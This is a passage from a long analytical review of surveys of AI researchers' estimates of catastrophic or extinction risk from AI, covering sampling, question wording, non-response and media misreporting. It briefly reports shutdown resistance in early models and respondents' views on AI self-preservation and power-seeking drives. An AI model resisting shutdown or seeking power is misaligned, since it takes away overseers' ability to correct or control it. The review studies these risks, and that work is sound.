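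Machine-learning researchers took up the ideas they could turn into a test or a training method and left most of the others. Few of them work on logical uncertainty, and Silva's count of about eight agent-foundations papers in 2025 shows how little of MIRI's original programme reached the main conferences. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer is still much better known among philosophers and alignment theorists than among engineers. Many of the researchers who took up the testable ideas were already worried about AI risk, so their interest is not an independent judgement by the field as a whole.

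Even wide uptake would not confirm a high probability of catastrophe. Aircraft engineers study engine failures caused by bird strikes because the danger is real, but the amount of research does not imply that most flights will crash. Much of the research is meant to lower the risk. If Schoen and colleagues' training method works outside the laboratory, it will reduce the likelihood of Bostrom's scenario while making his concept more useful.

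A result such as shutdown resistance can change someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, but how much depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose someone puts that chance at 10% and thinks shutdown resistance in early models would be twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Seeing it moves their odds from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%. Someone who also started at 10%, but expected early models to misbehave in either case and engineers to correct them in the safe one, would stay at 10%. The experiment does not show whose expectations are better.

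In 2016, Open Philanthropy accepted that the alignment problem was important, credited MIRI with describing it early and funded more work on it. But it thought MIRI assigned an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents.

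## Surveys of published AI researchers

A survey can show whether MIRI's estimates are unusual among AI researchers. AI Impacts has run four such surveys since 2016, all led by Katja Grace.

Its sampling frame, the list of people from which it draws respondents, consists of authors at leading machine-learning venues. That leaves out most conceptual writers, who publish books, philosophy articles or workshop papers instead, so nobody can explain a high number by saying that Bostrom and Yudkowsky answered. (Their ideas may still have influenced the people who did.)

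### How AI Impacts finds its respondents

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe their 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 and found email addresses for 92% of them. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In a pilot, they offered about 1,000 people $50 to take part and another 1,000 nothing. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so they offered everyone $50.

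| Survey | Whom AI Impacts invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 1,580 | 10% |

Portfolio reports that 2,052 people responded in 2024 and that AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580. On its website, AI Impacts describes its report on that survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. That must be an error, since its own 2023 survey was much larger.

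The 2024 survey misses conceptual writers, and AI Impacts, which ran it, thinks it probably also underweights staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues it sampled. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the list of venues omits the main conferences on AI ethics. AI Impacts had just expanded the list from two venues to six, and respondents from the original two gave very similar answers to the full sample. The choice among technical venues therefore seems to matter little, but this isn't evidence about how authors at an ethics conference would answer.

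### The questions on extinction

AI Impacts asks about catastrophe in two ways. In the first, respondents assume that somebody will eventually build high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

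Later, each respondent gets one of three versions of a question at random. In the basic version, respondents estimate how likely advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In the second, the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third adds a time limit to the basic version, "within the next 100 years".

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the medians and means for that year, and Grace and colleagues give the share of people who answered 10% or more:

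| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median estimate of 5% for an extremely bad outcome in 2016, and the median was also 5% in 2022. In December 2024, the median for the basic extinction question rose to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%.

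Researchers' views changed less between 2023 and 2024 than the doubling of the median from 5% to 10% would suggest. With all three versions of the extinction question combined, about 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. People prefer round numbers, so presumably few answer 7% or 8%, and a shift of four or five points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

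The means are much higher than the medians because some people give very high answers. If nine people say 10% and one says 90%, the median is 10% and the mean is 18%. In the combined answers for 2024, 26% of respondents gave at least 25%, which agrees with the upper quartile of 25% that Hanania reported. The 51% agrees with his median. His lower quartile of 1% is less certain because Portfolio's figures include nothing to compare it with.

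Some of the answers are inconsistent. In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 5% for extinction caused by AI and 10% for extinction caused by people's inability to control AI. The second is one kind of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Perhaps the mention of control made the scenario easier to imagine.

The question format also seems to matter. In 2023, nearly all respondents answered both the five-outcome question and one of the extinction questions. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9% when they divided 100% among five outcomes, while the mean for extinction or permanent disempowerment was between 14% and 19% when they filled in a single blank. The 9% figure should be at least as high as the others, because it assumes that HLMI will exist, unless some respondents regard permanent disempowerment as bad but not extremely bad.

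Because the sample is large, whether people like Bostrom and Yudkowsky count as AI researchers makes little difference to the median, the best-known number from these surveys. Suppose AI Impacts had added 100 conceptual writers to the 1,489 people who answered an extinction question in 2024, and all 100 had answered 90%. The share giving at least 10% would have risen from 51% to 54%, and the median would probably have stayed at 10%. The mean would have risen more, from 18.2% to 22.7%.

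### The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction

In March 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the *New York Times* that, in a 2022 survey of more than 700 researchers, half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction, or similar disempowerment, from future AI. Harris and Raskin, who run the Center for Humane Technology, shortened the claim in talks, and it became a slogan that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction.

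The survey was AI Impacts' second, and 738 people took part. But the median of 10% came from the question about human inability to control AI, which only 162 of them answered, so at least 81 people gave a figure of 10% or higher. Another 149 people answered the basic version of the question, and their median was 5%. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist (not the Margaret Mitchell quoted above), pointed out how few people had answered when she fact-checked the slogan in 2023.

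AI Impacts replies that the groups were small by design. It assigns the versions at random so that it can compare them without making the survey too long, and each group is an unbiased sample of all the respondents. This is a good reply, because with 162 people chosen at random, a reported share of 50% could be off by about eight percentage points in either direction, which would not change the overall result much. In the same survey, 559 people answered the question with five outcomes, and 48% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

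The slogan is also faulty because it relies on whichever extinction question had the higher median and omits disempowerment. AI Impacts' own first summary, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, instead gave the chance of an extremely bad outcome as 5%.

Respondents who quit partway may also have skewed the 2022 results. Only 73% finished that survey, and if the extinction question came at the end, as it did in 2023, more than a quarter may have left before reaching it. Dropouts can hardly have affected the 2023 results, as AI Impacts says, because 95% of respondents finished.

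The slogan has been roughly true since the 2024 survey, in which 51% of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the extinction question gave a probability of at least 10%. But AI Impacts admits that it doesn't know how much of that probability is for literal extinction, and that some written comments suggest the share is low.

### Objections to the wording

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part in 2023 after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist, which not every AI researcher believes. He thought that almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning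 researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen.

Grace replied that people need to know whether AI researchers think the risk is real, and that at least one survey should ask them. AI Impacts adds that half the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction.

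Dietterich's complaint that the survey assumes high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) applies only to the question with five outcomes. The three questions about extinction don't make that assumption, and their means were higher, so it cannot explain the worrying numbers. But he has a point about how people use the results, since somebody could have written an equally alarming headline if the median had been 1%.

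Van Erven is right that the answers show little about what respondents imagined. But more detail might not have made them less worried. They gave the highest answers to the version of the question that comes closest to describing how a disaster would happen, through people's inability to control AI.

### People who did not respond

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey did not respond. A reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, explained that this might matter because many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risk. Those researchers may not have opened the survey, and they would probably have answered differently from the people who responded.

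A 15% response rate is not unusual for a survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A low rate doesn't bias the results if respondents resemble nonrespondents, so AI Impacts looked for differences between the two groups.

AI Impacts first considered whether its name attracted people worried about AI. In 2022, Grace sent the invitation with different logos, including those of Oxford, MIRI and AI Impacts, and sometimes with none. Response rates were similar for the combinations she tried. She says this was not a careful experiment, but that she would probably have noticed a large effect.

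As Margaret Mitchell had guessed, senior researchers were less likely to respond to the AI Impacts survey. Those with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person on the list. Their answers were similar to everyone else's, with 59.0% giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. Time in the field made more difference. Among people with 20 years or more, the figure was 48.0%. AI Impacts describes the effect of seniority as small, which is fair for citations but less so for time in the field, where the gap is about ten points.

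Two other groups were less likely to take part. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people on the list. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the average rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so the results would have been slightly more pessimistic if they had responded as often as others.

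In AI Impacts' best test, described above, people who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everybody else. Excluding activists leaves the median at 5%, so they did not produce it.

The test is less useful for detecting the opposite bias. Dietterich had thought about the subject and did not take part because he disliked the questions, and others may have done the same. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. On the extreme assumption that all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share of people giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why, and only two of the 12 who used it mentioned objections to such research.

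A small difference across all non-respondents would have the same effect. The true median for an extremely bad outcome would be below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have given at least 5%, which is only nine points lower than the share of respondents who did.

Non-response therefore makes the exact median uncertain, but it doesn't change the fact that more than 1,500 published researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. This refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI takes the risk seriously.

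### Funding and forecasting skill

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Critics told Scientific American that these connections may have influenced how AI Impacts framed its questions about existential risk.

Grace answers that money for this work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money went to the respondents. She says in the AI Impacts FAQ that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to introduce some. She has also written a long list of arguments against the view that AI will cause extinction. Her group has published the questions and the anonymised answers, so anyone can check its analysis. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* accepted papers on three of the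 four surveys.

All this makes it unlikely that anyone rigged the results. But funders can influence the debate without being dishonest, by choosing which subjects get a large and careful survey. A foundation that cared mainly about discrimination would have paid for different questions, and newspapers would now quote different numbers.

The doubt about forecasting skill is harder to answer, and Grace and colleagues largely accept it. Their respondents are experts on AI research but not on forecasting. In the 2024 survey, the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about machines being able to do every occupation, the equivalent date was 2098. HLMI is defined by tasks, and occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The format of the question also affects the answers. In 2023, respondents who named a year for a given probability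 expected HLMI to take half as long as those who gave a probability for a given year.

Estimates of small probabilities may be especially unreliable. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who didn't.

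Grace replies that someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and wanted to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She also knows of no other study that has found such a large effect. Finally, she notes that respondents who had thought a good deal about AI's social impact, and so had probably seen some comparisons with unlikely events, gave answers similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents. This last reply is weaker than it looks, because people who already believe a risk is serious tend to spend more time thinking about it.

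Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and AI Impacts did not ask them to defend their numbers. Grace agrees that the numbers are rough guesses, but says governments have to act on somebody's guesses about AI, and the guesses of several thousand well-informed people may be better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. Even so, the 10% figure in these surveys summarizes researchers' opinions and should not be treated as a measurement of the risk.

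### Surveys by other groups

A 2019 survey of much the same population found a lower median. Baobao Zhang and colleagues wrote to people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS the year before, and 524 of 2,652 took part. The respondents' median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' surveys of 2016 and 2022. Zhang and another member of her team had also worked on the 2016 survey, so a difference in the teams' attitudes probably doesn't explain the gap. The median seems to vary by a few points even when the question is almost the same.

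Researchers at University College London (UCL), led by Cian O'Donovan, published a larger survey in 2025. AI Impacts says it was 53% larger than the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which implies about 4,250 respondents. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern.

The UCL result is compatible with AI Impacts' results. A person who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe may still name misinformation first, because it is happening now and is much more likely. AI Impacts' respondents also worry more about nearer problems. In 2024, 83% said that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, while only 46% said so of powerful AI with badly chosen goals, the danger that Bostrom and Yudkowsky write about. The UCL result is good evidence that extinction is not AI researchers'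 main worry, but it is little evidence of how likely they think extinction is.

AI Impacts objects that only 4% of the people contacted for the UCL survey responded, that the UCL team did not make clear how it chose them, and that it apparently excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires. The first two criticisms are substantial, although they come from a rival. The third now applies to AI Impacts as well, since it discarded 23% of its own responses in 2024 after finding that it had invited some people by mistake. The 4% response rate implies that the UCL team invited around 100,000 people, many more than AI Impacts did, and these must have included many researchers who have never published at the six venues.

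The Pew Research Center surveyed US-based authors and presenters at AI conferences. In results published in 2025, 56% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the American public. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Someone can expect a good outcome and still think that risk far too high, so the Pew result doesn't show that experts aren't worried, though people sometimes cite it that way.

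AAAI surveyed 475 people for its 2025 panel report on the future of AI research. About three-quarters thought that simply scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. They were judging one route to advanced AI, before the systems of 2026 existed, and were not estimating danger. This view could have lowered their probability for the first of Carlsmith's premises, but they might have expected another method to succeed.

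In a 2022 survey, Julian Michael and colleagues asked authors at computational linguistics conferences whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who took part, a large minority (36%) agreed. The question did not mention extinction or ask for a probability. "Plausibly" might mean 1% to one reader and 30% to another, so the result is hard to compare with a median probability.

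Experts can give high probabilities when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They gave each of 18 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if people carried on as usual. But their examples of a catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion. Losses of that size would be a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise and would leave humanity's prospects intact. If a journalist wrote that experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe, readers couldn't tell whether that meant this study or AI Impacts' survey.

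Opinion on slowing AI down may have changed since AI Impacts' last survey. In December 2024, 34% of its respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future, and 34% chose faster progress. Sandle reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The questions were different, so the increase may be smaller than it looks. Cybernews questioned only 103 people in a similar poll in October 2026, and even if they were a random sample, a result near 50% could be wrong by ten points either way.

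### Where the respondents agree

On some questions, AI Impacts' respondents come close to the large majority that a consensus requires. In 2023 they read a short argument by Stuart Russell about machines that pursue the exact goal people give them rather than what people want. One of its steps is a version of instrumental convergence. AI Impacts reports that 86% thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem.

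This is surprising given Field's finding that most of his respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence. Many machine-learning researchers may take the idea seriously when they read a one-paragraph explanation, particularly one from a well-known AI researcher. But only 31% thought the problem more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. When Grace and colleagues listed 11 traits that some advanced systems might have by 2043, taking action to gain power was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not.

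A large majority also want society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The share rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. However, AI Impacts defines this research broadly, as any work aimed mainly at reducing risks from AI, so respondents who care only about making today's systems easier to understand, and not about MIRI's kind of research, could also support it.

Respondents agree much less about the runaway progress Yudkowsky warned of. Grace's team described an argument that if AI systems did most research, technology could advance more than ten times faster within five years. In 2023, 29% thought the argument was likely to be right and 47% thought it unlikely, nearly the same split as in 2016.

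In the 2023 survey, 55% of respondents also said that concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet more than half gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Respondents may think that the public worries about the wrong things, or that a few percent is not much, but AI Impacts did not ask which they believed.

The researchers may not realise how much they differ. Their forecasts of when HLMI would arrive ranged over many decades, but only 10% believed they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the timing, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report of the 2023 results.

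Published AI researchers also disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Many are substantially concerned, but no single probability has the support of anything close to a large majority.

AI systems agree with each other far more than researchers do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to AI Impacts' basic question. Their median was also 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. About one in four of AI Impacts' human respondents in 2024 gave a higher answer than nearly all the models. The models probably learned the figure partly from reports of the surveys, so their answers do not count as 241 more expert opinions.

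## Surveys that compare groups of experts

AI Impacts gives one overall result for thousands of authors with very different interests. Other pollsters have asked several groups the same question and compared their answers, which shows more directly how much the result depends on who counts as an expert. Bostrom helped run the best-known of these surveys.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a short questionnaire they sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. Respondents had to assume that somebody would eventually build high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts defines HLMI more strictly. Respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (existential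 catastrophe)".

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| People at two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 6% |
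| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |

Weighting each group's average by its number of replies gives the average for everyone:

(43 × 18 + 72 × 24 + 26 × 6 + 29 × 8) / 170 = 17%

Without the people from the conferences, it is much lower:

(26 × 6 + 29 × 8) / 55 = 7%

(Müller and Bostrom print 18% for the whole sample. Rounding in the group figures explains at most half a point of the difference, and perhaps some people skipped the question.)

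The average more than halves when the conference groups are excluded, but philosophers alone don't explain this. Müller and Bostrom's labels suggest otherwise, since they call the conference groups "theoretical" and the other two "technical". Yet they also say that the vast majority of people at the AGI conferences do technical work, and those people gave the highest answers. If we put them with the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors, the average for the technical side is 16.7%, against 18% for the philosophy conference. The average answer therefore depends very little on whether people do technical work, but it is three times as high among people who went to one of these conferences as among those who didn't.

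That doesn't show that machine-learning researchers agreed with philosophers. Much of the technical work at AGI conferences in those years concerned hand-designed architectures and idealised agents rather than systems that learn from data. Attendees shared the belief that AI researchers should aim at general intelligence, and people who believe that tend to think it both possible and important. Their median probability that superintelligence would follow within 30 years of HLMI was 90%, while the other groups' medians were between 50% and 60%. On average, they gave a 28% probability to an extremely good outcome. They put more than half of their probability on the two extremes, extremely good and extremely bad, compared with 28% for the most-cited authors.

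Expecting superintelligence soon after HLMI can't be the whole explanation, though. The philosophy conference and the Greek association had nearly the same median on that question, 60% and 55%, but the philosophers' average for catastrophe was three times as high. The groups also differed little about timing, with median dates for a 50% chance of HLMI ranging from 2040 for the AGI conferences to 2050.

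Response rates also affected the overall figure. People from the AGI conferences made up a fifth of those invited and 42% of those who replied. If everyone had replied and each group's average had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been 12%.

Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted all three conferences, so the attendees knew who was sending the survey. The two men assume that most of the other people surveyed had never heard of them, and think this explains the different response rates. In their letter to the most-cited authors, they also mentioned that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book and gave its full title, which includes the word "Dangers". This gave researchers who thought the subject silly some reason not to reply.

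Dreyfus, who had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, certainly refused for that reason. He wrote, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought that talk of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of how all work in AI had failed. Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 people who had not replied, pressed them by personal email and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but three answers are very few, and they compared only the dates, not the probabilities of catastrophe.

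The survey is also old. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to HLMI, more people chose cognitive science (48%) than artificial neural networks (40%), the method behind today's leading systems. The groups hardly differed on this. The survey still shows how the choice of experts changes an average, but it is poor evidence of what any of these groups would answer now.

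### An average probability is not a share of people

Müller and Bostrom's 18% was an average of the probabilities that respondents gave, but it was soon misreported as a share of experts. Naked Security's *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an ‘existential threat’*, published by the security company Sophos, reported that about 18% of experts believe AI will one day threaten humanity's existence.

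The average probability that experts give for a catastrophe can be very different from the share of experts who expect one. If 100 experts all put the chance at 18%, the average is 18% and none of them expects a catastrophe. If 18 of them are certain of catastrophe and 82 are certain there will be none, the average is still 18%. The average alone doesn't show whether everyone in a field is somewhat worried or a minority is very worried, and those findings would call for different headlines.

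Naked Security compounded the error with a second calculation. It assumed that everyone who hadn't replied was optimistic and concluded that one in twenty prominent AI researchers would still expect the end of days. This divides the 18% by roughly three, but the result is still an average, not a number of people.

Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* correctly splits Müller and Bostrom's result into about 20% for people in speculative fields and about 7% for ordinary technical researchers. But it wrongly says that 5% of 1,634 experts in the 2016 AI Impacts survey predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome. The 5% was the median probability respondents gave to that outcome, so about half of them gave that much or more. AI Impacts wrote to 1,634 people, and 352 replied.

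Dafoe and Russell give an actual share of people for one of Müller and Bostrom's groups. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, they report that more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. This includes outcomes well short of existential catastrophe, and more than half of the 29 who replied could be as few as 15 people. But it does show that the worry was not confined to a few outliers in that group.

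### Oren Etzioni's question to AAAI Fellows

Dafoe and Russell were answering another poll. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought that Bostrom had given the public a false idea of what AI researchers believe. In March 2016 he had the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) send one anonymous question to 193 of its Fellows, people it has honoured for sustained contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows replied, a response rate of 41%:

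| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

That September, Etzioni wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. According to Dafoe and Russell, he argued that 25 years is beyond the foreseeable horizon, so 92.5% of the Fellows considered superintelligence too remote to worry about.

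Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll himself, and his answer of "more than 25 years" put him among the experts who supposedly weren't worried. Bostrom would have been miscounted too. He had written that the dates in his own surveys gave too little probability to a late arrival, and *Superintelligence* does not depend on a breakthrough being near.

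They are right about the inference. A person can expect a danger in 40 years and think that people should start preparing for it now, and Dafoe and Russell point out that Etzioni's reasoning would also have dismissed climate change. They add that the same numbers would have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. (They don't quite support that one either, since someone can expect a thing without thinking it inevitable.)

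Etzioni's poll is still useful. The 20 Fellows who answered "never" presumably did not fear superintelligence, and a quarter is a large share of such a distinguished group. His list of experts was also better than any of Müller and Bostrom's for measuring opinion among established AI researchers. It had no connection to Bostrom's conferences, and it produced a higher response rate than the list of the 100 most-cited authors and nearly three times as many replies. But his 80 answers were to a question about something else. Müller and Bostrom asked the relevant question and got only 29 answers from the top of the field. In 2016 nobody had asked a large number of senior AI researchers how dangerous superintelligence would be.

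In March 2016, the answer "more than 25 years" meant any time after March 2041. AI Impacts' respondents in December 2024 gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042, so a Fellow who chose that answer may have had in mind a date that many researchers now consider quite close.

Etzioni published a short response in November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow in his article who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, having already apologised to Bostrom privately. He agreed that people should avoid personal attacks, that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He said they still differed on many details and that time would tell. He did not defend his inference that superintelligence is not a threat because it is far off.

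### Safety researchers, academics and industry staff

Field's 2025 survey divides AI professionals by job. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, and got 111 replies. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and these are some of the averages:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
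| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

On whether people overstate the risk, the safety researchers differ from everyone else by nearly two points out of a possible four. Academics and industry staff give similar answers, not far from the neutral 3. On average they also agree that technical researchers should be concerned about the risk, so they are hardly dismissing it, even if some of them think it is exaggerated.

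Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample. There were probably seven of them, because all nine of their averages in Field's results are multiples of one-seventh (1.57, for example, is 11/7 rounded). A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance even with so few people. But seven people who mostly came through one Cambridge fellowship can't represent a worldwide field, and a different seven might have given noticeably different answers.

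The row about existing methods suggests that some of the disagreement is about what current AI methods can achieve, rather than about danger. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Safety researchers were much more inclined to think that existing methods could produce it. Someone who doubts this has reason to call the risk overstated, even if they accept every argument about what such a system would do. Whether existing methods are enough is a question about machine learning, and the academics and industry staff have at least as much relevant knowledge as the safety researchers. AI has advanced a good deal since Field asked, so all three groups might answer differently today.

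Field's other main result is that the respondents who knew the safety concepts least also worried least. 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence. The relation is real but weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% (the correlation squared) of the differences in that view. Other comparisons make the relation look stronger. Only 15% of people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always turn a bad AI off, compared with 41% of those who knew it less well.

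Field suggests that scepticism comes more from not knowing the alignment literature than from disagreeing with it, but his own data give a reason to doubt this. Although most respondents barely knew the phrase "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Many had evidently met the idea, or thought of it themselves, without learning what alignment researchers call it, so a vocabulary test will underestimate how many people know the idea.

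### People who work on the risk

Some pollsters have surveyed only people who specialise in AI risk. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The first asked how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity does too little technical research on AI safety. The second asked how likely the same loss is as a result of AI systems not doing what the people who deploy them intended. *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, which Bensinger posted before the results so that readers could guess them, gives the wording of both questions.

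Neither of Bensinger's questions mentions extinction. If humans lived comfortably on Earth for a million years but a badly designed AI prevented them from ever settling other planets, someone who thinks those settlements would have been enormously valuable could count this as a drastic loss, though most newspaper readers would not call it a disaster. High answers to Bensinger's questions are therefore not directly comparable with high answers to AI Impacts'.

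*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports lower numbers from a similar survey, sent in August 2020 to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, including staff at MIRI, Open Philanthropy and Bostrom's institute. Seventy-five (56%) replied. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. AI Impacts' respondents gave a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome in both 2016 and 2022. People at the organisations most closely associated with the worry therefore gave about twice the figure of ordinary machine-learning authors.

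This gap is smaller than the public dispute suggests. Half of these specialists put the risk at 10% or less. By December 2024, the published authors' median for extinction or disempowerment had also reached 10%, though they answered a differently worded question four years after the specialists did. Yudkowsky's near-certainty is far from the typical view in the specialist survey, and counting specialists as experts would not produce a consensus for it.

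The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction before 2050, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the highest estimates, 60% to 80%, came from three professors of mathematics at Chalmers University of Technology. Others thought the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and some said nobody knows enough to give an estimate.

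The three most pessimistic people in the survey hold chairs in mathematics, so they are neither philosophers nor, by job title, AI researchers. They may still do technical machine-learning work, which includes analysing learning systems mathematically, but their job titles don't show whether they do. They also work at the same university and may well have discussed the subject, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than that of three strangers. Their answers still have a large effect on the average in such a small survey. If three of 50 people answered 70% and everyone else answered zero, the average would be about 4%.

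### Whether knowledge causes worry

People who specialise in AI risk worry about it more than other AI researchers do. One explanation is that they know the arguments and the arguments are convincing. Another is that people who were worried before they knew the arguments chose to work on AI risk.

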